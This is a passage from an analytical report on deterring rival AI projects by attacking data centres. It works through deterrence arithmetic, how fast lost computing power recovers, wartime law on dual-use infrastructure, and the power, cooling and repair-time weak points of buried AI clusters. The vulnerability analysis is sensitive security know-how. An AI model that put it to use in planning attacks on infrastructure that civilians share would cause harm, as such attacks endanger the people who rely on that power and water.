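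Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues raised a more basic problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argued that a state would lose its AI programme whether it gave in to the threat or ignored it and was attacked, so it is unclear why it would give in.

A little arithmetic helps here. Suppose that finishing a project is worth V to its owner, that the project costs C, and that an attack would stop it with probability p. Going ahead is worth (1 − p)V − C on average, and giving up at the start is worth nothing. The owner should give up only if

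p > 1 − C/V

If a successful project is worth ten times its cost, the threat of an attack will deter the owner only if the attack is more than 90 per cent likely to work. Burial raises the cost of the project. If it doubles the cost, that threshold falls to 80 per cent. But if burial also cuts the attacker's chance of success from 95 per cent to 60, an owner who would have stopped will now go ahead.

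The sums leave out any other harm an attack might bring the owner, such as a wider war, and the risk of such harm would make deterrence easier. They also assume that an attack ends the project, when it may only delay it. Still, they show why the two sides disagree. Hendrycks and Khoja rely mainly on C, arguing that even a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. Supporters of burial are relying on a lower p.

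So far the Gulf is the only real example of a threat to AI infrastructure followed by a response. It is an imperfect example because the UAE was not trying to dominate anyone. The UAE responded to Iran's attacks and threats by redesigning the campus to be harder to hit rather than abandoning it.

### How long lost computing power stays lost

Even a successful attack may not hold a country back for long if the country keeps buying chips. Suppose its stock of AI computing power is doubling every year. An attack destroys 90 per cent of it, but the factories keep delivering on schedule. If the stock before the attack was 1, then t years later it is

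2^t − 0.9

The country regains its original stock of chips after about 11 months, because the year's deliveries alone equal that stock. Without the attack, it would have had eight times the original stock after three years, and the attack delays this by less than two months. The delay would be shorter for a larger target.

The attacker could make the delay much longer by continuing to destroy new data centres as they opened, or by attacking the few factories that make advanced chips. If it always destroyed 90 per cent of the new chips too, the country would have a tenth of the chips it would otherwise have had and would stay about 3.3 years behind. Attacking the factories would do little to chips already installed, so it would work best early, when there was least evidence that the project was dangerous. It would also hurt every other country that buys from those factories.

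The defender can shorten the delay by taking chips from other users. If the leading project uses a quarter of the country's computing power and an attack destroys half of the total, giving the project everything left would give it twice the computing power it had before the attack. Other businesses would suffer, and the chips might be in the wrong places for a single training run, but a frightened government could accept both. Better software, which an attack on buildings cannot undo, also lets the same chips do more each year.

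All this assumes that funding continues. Investors and insurers might well refuse to pay for buildings that are repeatedly bombed, and then the state would have to pay. The assumed growth rate is also only a round number. But under most reasonable assumptions, a single round of attacks on data centres would only delay a rich and determined country, by months or a few years.

Functional defeat compares better with destruction when computing power is growing fast, because the chips in any one cluster soon become a small part of the total. It then matters less whether an attacker destroys the chips or only stops them for a year. Either way the attacker gains time, and the value of the attack depends on how that time compares with the time the attacker needs.

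### A shutdown compared with destruction

Cutting power or cooling seems a milder threat than blowing up a data centre. Fewer people are likely to die, and the owner keeps its chips, which may be worth tens of billions of dollars. The attacker can also offer to let service resume in return for inspections, which it couldn't do if it had destroyed the building.

A shutdown is harder to sustain, though, because the attacker has to keep striking, as at Iran's missile tunnels. Five raids on a substation over a year could easily provoke more anger than one raid on a server hall, and each gives the owner another occasion to retaliate. On MAIM's escalation ladder, Hendrycks and colleagues put physical attacks on data centres and on their power plants on the same step, one above cyberattacks on either, so they treat the method of attack as more important than the target.

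The owner of a buried site may not be able to tell a limited attack from the start of a larger one. If the power fails and the portals collapse, the people inside may expect troops or heavier bombs next. A quiet cyberattack causes less of that fear, but the owner may also miss the warning it was meant to give.

Data centres often stand in one state and serve another. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that strikes on them can spread a conflict to other countries. Iran may have partly intended this. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* interprets the Iranian attacks as an attempt to restore deterrence by hurting America's Gulf allies and using up their air defences.

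### Power and water that civilians share

A government would need a legal right to use force before attacking a rival's AI project in peacetime. The UN Charter allows force in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and some governments extend this to imminent attacks. On any ordinary reading, training a model is neither an actual nor an imminent armed attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war and that norms will change as governments understand the danger. They may be right that norms will change, but current law does not treat such a bid as an act of war.

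The law of armed conflict applies no matter who started the war, as Just Security notes in its analysis of the Amazon strikes. An attacker may aim only at military objectives. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. "Neutralising" includes functional defeat, so the rule also applies to attacks that do only temporary damage. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but according to another Just Security article, this definition binds all states as customary law.

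The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026) points out that the law treats an object as either a military objective or protected. It has no "dual-use" category, although people often use that term for data centres and power stations because soldiers and civilians both rely on them. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, in *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War*, worry that armies use the term to blur the legal distinction and justify attacks on electrical facilities and other civilian infrastructure.

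Whether a data centre is a lawful target depends on what it is doing when it is attacked. A server hall running targeting software for an army probably is one, unlike a hall running payroll for shops. Cloud companies may keep both kinds of work on the same machines, and an attacker will rarely know when they do. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Opinio Juris, 2026) concludes that Iran's strikes were probably war crimes. That may be right, but it depends partly on facts about the data centres' customers that Amazon and Iran have not made public.

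A substation that feeds a military AI cluster may be a lawful target even if it also feeds a city, but the attacker must not strike it if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Hospitals, pumps and sewage works can fail within hours of losing power. If the cluster has enough generator fuel to run for a fortnight, an attack on the substation could black out the city without affecting the cluster, which would be very hard to justify.

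The 1977 treaty gives water extra protection. It forbids attacks meant to deny civilians their drinking water, including attacks that make the supply useless without destroying it. An attack meant only to stop a cluster's cooling could still break the law if it left people without enough to drink. This problem would arise in the Gulf if a cooling system drew on the desalination plants that supply much of the region's drinking water.

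When several targets would give a similar advantage, the treaty also requires attackers to choose the one they can attack with the least harm. For a cluster with its own power station and cooling, that would usually be the private equipment rather than the public grid. A separate supply therefore makes a data centre easier to attack lawfully, because attacking a shared supply would put the neighbours at risk. Hendrycks and colleagues want large data centres built far from cities for much the same reason.

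## Power, cooling and repair time in a buried AI cluster

An AI cluster stops soon after it loses power or cooling, so the value of burying one depends on how much of each it needs and how quickly the owner can restore them. In a buried cluster with an IT load of 100 megawatts (MW), the computers draw 100 MW of electricity and give off the same amount of heat.

Pumps, fans and chillers need power too. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates a site's peak demand by multiplying its IT load by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others. The example site would therefore draw 120 to 140 MW at peak. The estimates below count only the 100 MW the computers use, so they are somewhat low.

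This is a small cluster by current standards. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) estimates that the site Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had the most IT power of any operating site in November 2026, at about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2, which it still ranks first by computing capacity, had about 946 MW. About four in five such estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figures for either site would be roughly ten times those in the example.

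Fordow used far less power than the cluster would. If each of its roughly 3,000 centrifuges drew 1 kW, including its share of pumps, lights and ventilation, the plant would have needed 3 MW. The assumed 1 kW is probably too high, but even if the real figure were 3 kW, the cluster would need 11 times as much power as Fordow.

### Getting the heat out

According to Sty's *Designing for AI Workloads*, an AI rack can draw more than 100 kilowatts, while older air-cooled halls were built for racks that draw 10 to 20. The example cluster would have about 1,000 AI racks of this kind. Air cannot easily carry heat away from equipment that dense, so engineers pump liquid through metal "cold plates" fixed to the chips. Cold plates remove 70 to 80 per cent of a server's heat, according to Davis and Bizo (2023) in *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*. Fans remove the rest. The liquid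 passes its heat to a second water loop, which carries it out of the hall.

The heat then has to go into air, water or rock. If outside air does the whole job, the flow required is

P / (ρ × c × ΔT)

where P is the heat in watts, ρ the density of air (1.2 kilograms per cubic metre), c its heat capacity (about 1,000 joules per kilogram per degree) and ΔT the rise in its temperature. Warming the air by 15 degrees takes about 5,500 cubic metres a second. At 10 metres a second, a brisk wind, the duct would need a cross-section of 550 square metres. That is 11 or 12 tunnels the size of the portals at Pickaxe Mountain to bring the air in, and as many again to let it out. Each would need valves to keep out blast.

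Water carries heat in much less space than air does. If it warms by 10 degrees, 2.4 cubic metres a second is enough, and a pipe about a metre across can carry that, so moving the heat out of the mountain is fairly easy. But the water has to cool before it returns, and unless there is a river, lake or fjord nearby, the cooling equipment has to stand in the open air.

That equipment may be a dry cooler, a large radiator with fans. *Estimating data center water use* (2026) describes a design that supplies liquid to the racks at 40 to 50°C and needs no chillers as long as the outside air is sufficiently cooler than that. This suits Norway much better than the Gulf, where summer afternoons can reach 45°C.

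A cooling tower uses less air because it evaporates some of the water. Each kilogram that evaporates takes away about 2.45 million joules, so the daily loss is

P × 86,400 / 2,450,000 kilograms

or about 3,500 cubic metres for 100 MW. The owner also has to drain and replace some water to stop minerals building up, which typically adds a quarter to a half. The Modern War Institute puts the use of some larger data centres at up to 5 million gallons (19,000 cubic metres) a day. By this formula, that would remove about 540 MW of heat by evaporation, which is a believable load for a large site. Putting the towers inside the mountain would protect them, but they would still need something like 1,000 to 2,000 cubic metres of air a second to carry off the vapour.

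A sealed site could instead store its heat in a reservoir, like the "heat sink" in the Corps of Engineers manual. Water that warms by 20 degrees absorbs about 84 million joules per cubic metre, so the cluster would use up about 100,000 cubic metres a day, enough to fill a cube 47 metres on each side. A month would take 3 million cubic metres, and digging a cavern for that much water would be a far bigger job than excavating the computer halls.

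The rock seems to offer free cooling. Miller reports that the Boyers mine in Pennsylvania stays at 53 to 55°F (about 12°C). But rock conducts heat slowly, and the layer nearest the hall soon warms up. If the wall stays ΔT degrees warmer than the rock originally was, the heat entering each square metre after a time t is

k × ΔT / √(π × a × t)

where k is the rock's conductivity and a its diffusivity, a measure of how fast warmth spreads through it. For granite, with k about 3 watts per metre per degree and a about 1.3 millionths of a square metre a second, a wall held 20 degrees warmer takes up about 100 watts per square metre after one day. Absorbing 100 MW would need a square kilometre of bare wall, or 25 kilometres of tunnel 10 metres wide and 10 metres high. After a month the rock would take up only about 18 watts per square metre, and the tunnel would have to be nearly 140 kilometres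 long.

| Way of removing the heat | 100 MW cluster | New Carlisle (about 1,037 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside air, warmed by 15 degrees | 5,500 m³ a second | 57,000 m³ a second |
| River or sea water, warmed by 10 degrees | 2.4 m³ a second | 25 m³ a second |
| Evaporation | 3,500 m³ of water a day | 37,000 m³ a day |
| Sealed reservoir, warmed by 20 degrees | 100,000 m³ of water a day | 1.1 million m³ a day |
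| Bare granite, 20 degrees warmer, after one day | 1 km² of wall | 10 km² of wall |

These are order-of-magnitude figures, and choosing different temperatures could change any of them by a factor of two. Even so, a buried cluster can store enough cooling for minutes or hours, but to run for weeks it needs equipment outside or a large natural supply of cold water.

The outdoor equipment also shows how big the cluster is. Epoch AI sometimes infers a data centre's IT power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and it has also used thermal images in its research. Even if the racks were hidden underground, their heat would still have to leave the facility.

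### Supplying the power

The simplest way to power a buried cluster is with a cable from the public grid. The cable can run through rock, but the grid and most of the transformers that step down its voltage are on the surface.

A site that burns diesel instead would use

P × 86,400 / (η × E)

cubic metres of fuel a day, where η is the share of the fuel's energy that becomes electricity (about 40 per cent) and E is the energy in a cubic metre of diesel (about 36 billion joules). This comes to 600 cubic metres, or 20 large tanker lorries, every day. A month's reserve would be 18,000 cubic metres. New Carlisle would need more than 200 lorries a day.

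The engines would also need an exhaust and something like 150 cubic metres of air a second. That is much less air than cooling requires, but a sealed site couldn't supply it for long. Miller reports that Pionen, a data centre 100 feet (30 metres) under Stockholm, gets its backup power from German submarine diesels. It therefore has the same need for outside air.

Diesel generators turn 60 per cent of the fuel's energy into waste heat, which is 150 MW in this case. Some of it leaves with the exhaust. If the engines were inside the mountain, the cooling system would have to remove much of the rest, as well as the heat from the computers.

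Batteries need no air, but running the site for a day would take 2,400 megawatt-hours. Large grid batteries come in shipping containers that hold about 5 megawatt-hours each, so the site would need nearly 500 containers. At this scale, batteries are useful for little more than supplying power until the generators start.

A small nuclear reactor would remove the need for fuel lorries, since it can run for a year or more between refuellings. But reactors turn only about a third of their heat into electricity. Producing 100 MW of power would leave 200 MW of waste heat. Adding the computers' 100 MW, the site would have to shed 300 MW, three times the heat from the computers alone. Removing it by evaporation would take about 10,600 cubic metres of water a day. A reactor of this size also keeps producing heat after it shuts down, about 20 MW at first and 1 to 2 MW after a day, so its cooling has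 to keep working even when the cluster's cooling has failed.

### The first minutes after cooling stops

When the mains supply fails at a data centre, batteries keep the computers running until generators start. *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a research proposal from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, notes that chillers and pumps typically have no battery backup. For a short time, the computers may therefore produce full heat with nothing to remove it.

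Air-cooled halls could usually tolerate a loss of cooling for at least a minute and often for several, but restarting a cooling plant takes longer. ACHR News' *The heat is on but the CRACs are off* describes a model of an older air-cooled site in which the first generator supplied power 10 seconds after the failure, but full cooling did not return for eight and a half minutes. The modellers used cautious assumptions throughout.

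Liquid-cooled machines have less time. ASHRAE cites measurements in which servers had to slow down about 30 seconds after the liquid stopped flowing. Those servers were rated at no more than 160 watts, and a single AI chip can now draw 1,000 watts or more. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* gives a limit of under a second for a high-power chip. Vertiv sells cooling and backup equipment, so it has a reason to choose the worst case.

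The estimates vary because they depend on how much material shares the heat. The temperature of an uncooled object rises at a rate of

P / C

where C is its heat capacity, the energy needed to warm it by one degree. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) works through a 5-kilowatt module weighing 25 kilograms. It warms by 0.4 degrees a second and uses up a 25-degree margin in about a minute. The module is meant for a data centre in orbit, but the sum is the same underground. If a 1,000-watt chip heats only a kilogram of copper attached to it, the rate is 2.6 degrees a second and the margin lasts about 10 seconds. With less metal, or poor contact between the chip and the plate, it would be shorter still.

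Chips have sensors that slow them down and then cut their power before they overheat, so they usually shut down rather than melt. Vertiv warns that the server's memory, power regulators and storage may lack equivalent protection as heat builds up around them. ASHRAE also considers rapid temperature rises a risk to hardware and advises adding thermal inertia, according to Data Center Dynamics' *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory*.

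Owners can keep the cooling going for the necessary minutes at fairly low cost. They can run the pumps on batteries while the chillers restart on generators, an arrangement that Cundall's *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* mentions, and add a tank of cool water to the loop. At 100 MW, with the water warming by 20 degrees, eight and a half minutes of cooling takes about 600 cubic metres of water, which would fill a cubic tank 8.5 metres on each side. An hour takes 4,300 cubic metres. A buried cluster with battery-powered pumps and a tank of this kind should have time to shut down properly even if every outside connection fails at once.

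### What survives a shutdown

During training, a cluster regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and everything else needed to resume the run. After a power failure, engineers restart the run from the latest checkpoint. If the cluster saves one every half hour, a sudden failure loses 15 minutes of work on average and half an hour at most. With a few minutes' warning, the engineers may be able to save a new checkpoint and lose almost nothing.

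Checkpoints are large but fairly easy to copy. For a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), a full checkpoint might take 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes. A link that carries 100 gigabits a second could send it to another site in about 19 minutes. The finished model alone, at 2 bytes per parameter, would take less than three minutes. The owner can therefore keep recent copies hundreds of kilometres away, so even the total loss of the hall would not destroy the model. Copies inside the hall would also survive a power cut, because discs and flash storage keep their data without electricity.

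Davis and Bizo point out that batch computing, including neural network training, generally tolerates interruption better than systems that serve users around the clock. A week's stoppage delays a training run by about a week, but it cuts off customers immediately.

The chips survive an orderly shutdown because they stop producing heat as soon as the current stops and have no moving parts. The capacitors in the orbital module's example circuit hold about 800 joules. A centrifuge rotor with a rim speed of 340 metres a second carries about 58,000 joules per kilogram, all of which it must release as it slows. This is why the loss of power at Natanz may have wrecked centrifuges, while the same event at a cluster would probably leave nearly all the chips usable.

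A long stoppage is more harmful underground than on the surface. Mines and tunnels often need pumps to remove groundwater. If 10 litres a second leaked into a hall with a floor of 20,000 square metres, the water would rise about 4 centimetres a day once the pumps stopped, and would reach the lower servers within a week or two. Damp air could also corrode contacts after the hall cooled. Builders can avoid the flooding by sloping the tunnels so that water drains out without pumps, which is easier in a hillside than in a deep mine. Even in a dry hall, some equipment will fail on restart, and bringing up 1,000 racks safely could take days or weeks.

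### How long replacements take

If a shutdown leaves the computers intact, the repair time depends on the power and cooling equipment, much of which is now scarce because so many companies are building data centres.

Large transformers take the longest to replace. A survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in the second quarter of 2025, reported by Power Magazine, found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect generators to the grid. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* gives about the same average, and three to five years for the largest transformers. There is little sign that the wait has shortened since. In November 2026, Tuddenham wrote in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* that the wait had grown from about six months to more than two years within four years.

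The supply of transformers may also get worse. Tuddenham reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect the United States to be almost 15 per cent short of them over the next four years if demand stays high, and about 25 per cent short if trade is disrupted too. A war that damaged data centres could easily disrupt trade too.

Estimates for switchgear, the equipment that routes power and isolates faults, vary more. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) puts the average wait at 44 weeks. *Supply chain* (2026), by the construction consultancy Linesight, gives a range from the low 30s to 40 weeks for standard electrical equipment in much of the American market. The wait for medium-voltage switchgear can reach 80 weeks in North America, according to McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out*. Chillers and cooling towers are easier to get, with waits of roughly 20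 to 43 weeks worldwide.

| Equipment | Wait for a new order | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | About 128 weeks; 3 to 5 years for the biggest | Keep spares, or put some underground if the tunnels are wide enough |
| Large generators | 100 to 105 weeks in the Americas | Duplicate them; put them underground with air intakes and exhausts |
| Switchgear | 30 to 44 weeks, sometimes 80 | Put it underground, and keep duplicates in separate halls |
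| Chillers | 20 to 43 weeks | Put them underground, as they pass their heat to water |
| Cooling towers | 20 to 43 weeks | Spread them out and store spares; the working towers need outside air |

These are the waits from order to delivery for ordinary customers. An owner in an emergency may get a transformer much sooner by taking one from another of its projects or outbidding a utility. Yury Dvorkin, who led the Johns Hopkins study, expects suppliers to deliver first to "whoever can pay the highest premium". Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, asked the head of security at an AI data centre how long it would take to get back online after losing one key component. He guessed a year, or six months at the least. That is one person's estimate, but it is consistent with the owner getting to the front of the queue. Harris and Harris also think special government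 powers could shorten the waits considerably.

Sp ​are equipment would shorten repair times most. Linesight estimates that equipment with long delivery times accounts for 35 to 40 per cent of the capital cost of projects like data centres. A complete second set would add about that much to the cost of the building, plus the cost of tunnels to store it in. This is a smaller share of the cost of the whole cluster, because the chips usually cost more than the building. Hydropower companies have kept transformers in caverns for decades, so the engineering is familiar. The main difficulty is size, because a large transformer can weigh well over 100 tonnes and has to fit through the portal.

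Data cables are the easiest connection to duplicate. Fibre is thin and cheap, crews can usually splice a broken cable within days, and an owner can run several cables out of the mountain by different routes.

### Why a cluster is harder to keep running than a missile base

A missile base with several connected entrances can launch as long as one is open, so an attacker has to close all of them. A cluster needs power, cooling and usually a network connection at the same time, so losing any one of them can stop it.

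Suppose repeated attacks and repairs leave each of three entrances open 80 per cent of the time. If they open and close independently, the base has a way out for

1 − 0.2³ = 99.2 per cent

of the time. Now suppose that attacks leave a cluster's power, its cooling and its network each working 80 per cent of the time. The cluster can run for only

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51 per cent

of it. With one more thing that it cannot do without, such as fresh water for the cooling towers, the figure falls to 41 per cent.

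The owner can recover most of the loss by duplicating each supply. Two independent power lines that each work 80 per cent of the time leave the site without power only 4 per cent of the time. If the cooling and the network are duplicated as well, all three work at once for 0.96³, or 88 per cent, of the time. With three independent supplies of each, this rises to 98 per cent.

Duplicate power and cooling systems help only if they fail separately. Two power lines that meet at one substation will both be lost if it fails, and two sets of pumps on the same electrical circuit will stop together. Cooling also depends on power, because the pumps and fans need electricity.

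How long the cluster runs also depends on whether its three utilities fail at the same time. If they all failed and recovered together, the cluster would run 80 per cent of the time, the same as if it depended on only one utility. If they always failed at different times, it would run only 40 per cent of the time. The owner therefore gains by restoring all the utilities together and doing planned work on them in the same few days. This differs from Iran's missile bases, where crews gained by staggering their repairs so that some entrance was always open.

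Frequent power cuts add downtime because engineers have to restart the cluster after each one. If a restart takes two days, an attack that cuts the power for one day puts the cluster out of use for three. A site that lost power for one day in every five would then be out of use 60 per cent of the time.

The multiplication rule is too pessimistic in two respects. First, it is all-or-nothing, whereas a cluster can run at part load. With all its power and half its coolers, a cluster can keep about half its chips running, though a training run planned for all of them would need rearranging. Second, a training run can continue for a time without an outside connection if its data are already in the hall. Leaving out the network raises the example from 51 to 64 per cent. The higher figure doesn't apply to a cluster that serves users, because it does no useful work when they can't reach it.

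### A surface and a buried cluster after the same attack

In a hypothetical case, an attack destroys all the power and cooling equipment outside two 100 MW clusters, one in an ordinary building and the other in a mountain. It also destroys half the servers at the surface site, as a fire might, but leaves the halls in the mountain untouched.

Each cluster would cost about $3 billion, excluding the tunnels, at the price of the first phase of Stargate UAE, which is $30 billion for a gigawatt. If two-thirds of that is computing equipment and, using Linesight's figure, 35 to 40 per cent of the rest is power and cooling equipment, the servers are worth $2 billion and the power and cooling equipment about $400 million. The surface owner loses about $1.4 billion of equipment and the owner of the buried site loses $400 million, so burial saves $1 billion of servers.

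It may not have saved any time. Assume that replacement servers take 40 weeks to arrive and install.

| Time to restore power and cooling | Surface cluster back at full capacity | Buried cluster back at full capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks, with spares ready | 40 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 40 weeks, with emergency purchases | 40 weeks | 40 weeks |
| 128 weeks, waiting for a new transformer | 128 weeks | 128 weeks |

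The buried site restarts sooner than the surface site only if the owner can restore the utilities before new servers would have arrived, so whether burial shortens the stoppage depends on the stock of spares. Even in the first row, the surface site might have half its servers running after a month if the building was still sound, so the difference in lost computing would be smaller than the restart dates suggest.

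The savings from burial also depend on the share of servers destroyed at the surface site. Burial would have saved nothing if the attack had damaged only the outdoor equipment, but $2 billion of servers if it had burned down the whole building, as a larger attack might. The drone strikes in the Gulf damaged buildings, power and computers together, which suggests that some loss of servers is likely at a surface site.

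Idle chips also lose relative value. If a country's computing power doubles every year, a cluster that held a tenth of it at the start of a 128-week stoppage would hold less than 2 per cent by the end.

Moving the machines would be a better use of the time spent waiting for a new transformer. A thousand racks might fill about 100 lorries, and an owner with a spare building that already had power and liquid cooling could have them working again long before the transformer reached the mountain. The owner of a surface data centre could also move the surviving servers, but there would be fewer of them. The machines in a buried cluster can be moved only if a portal is open, so a closed entrance that hardly affects a working cluster could trap a disabled one. Few owners are likely to have 100 MW of suitable space empty, though a government could order other users to make room.

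If repairs took 28 days with spares ready, and a new strike came 5 days after each recovery, the cluster would run 15 per cent of the time, according to the S / (R + S) formula from the missile bases. The strikes would also use up 11 sets of outdoor equipment in a year. At $400 million each, these would cost $4.4 billion, more than the cluster itself, and no supplier could deliver them that fast. The owner's stock of spares could cover one attack, perhaps two or three. After that, the owner would have to wait for new transformers, unless its air defences could stop the strikes or the coolers were spread widely enough that each strike destroyed only a few.
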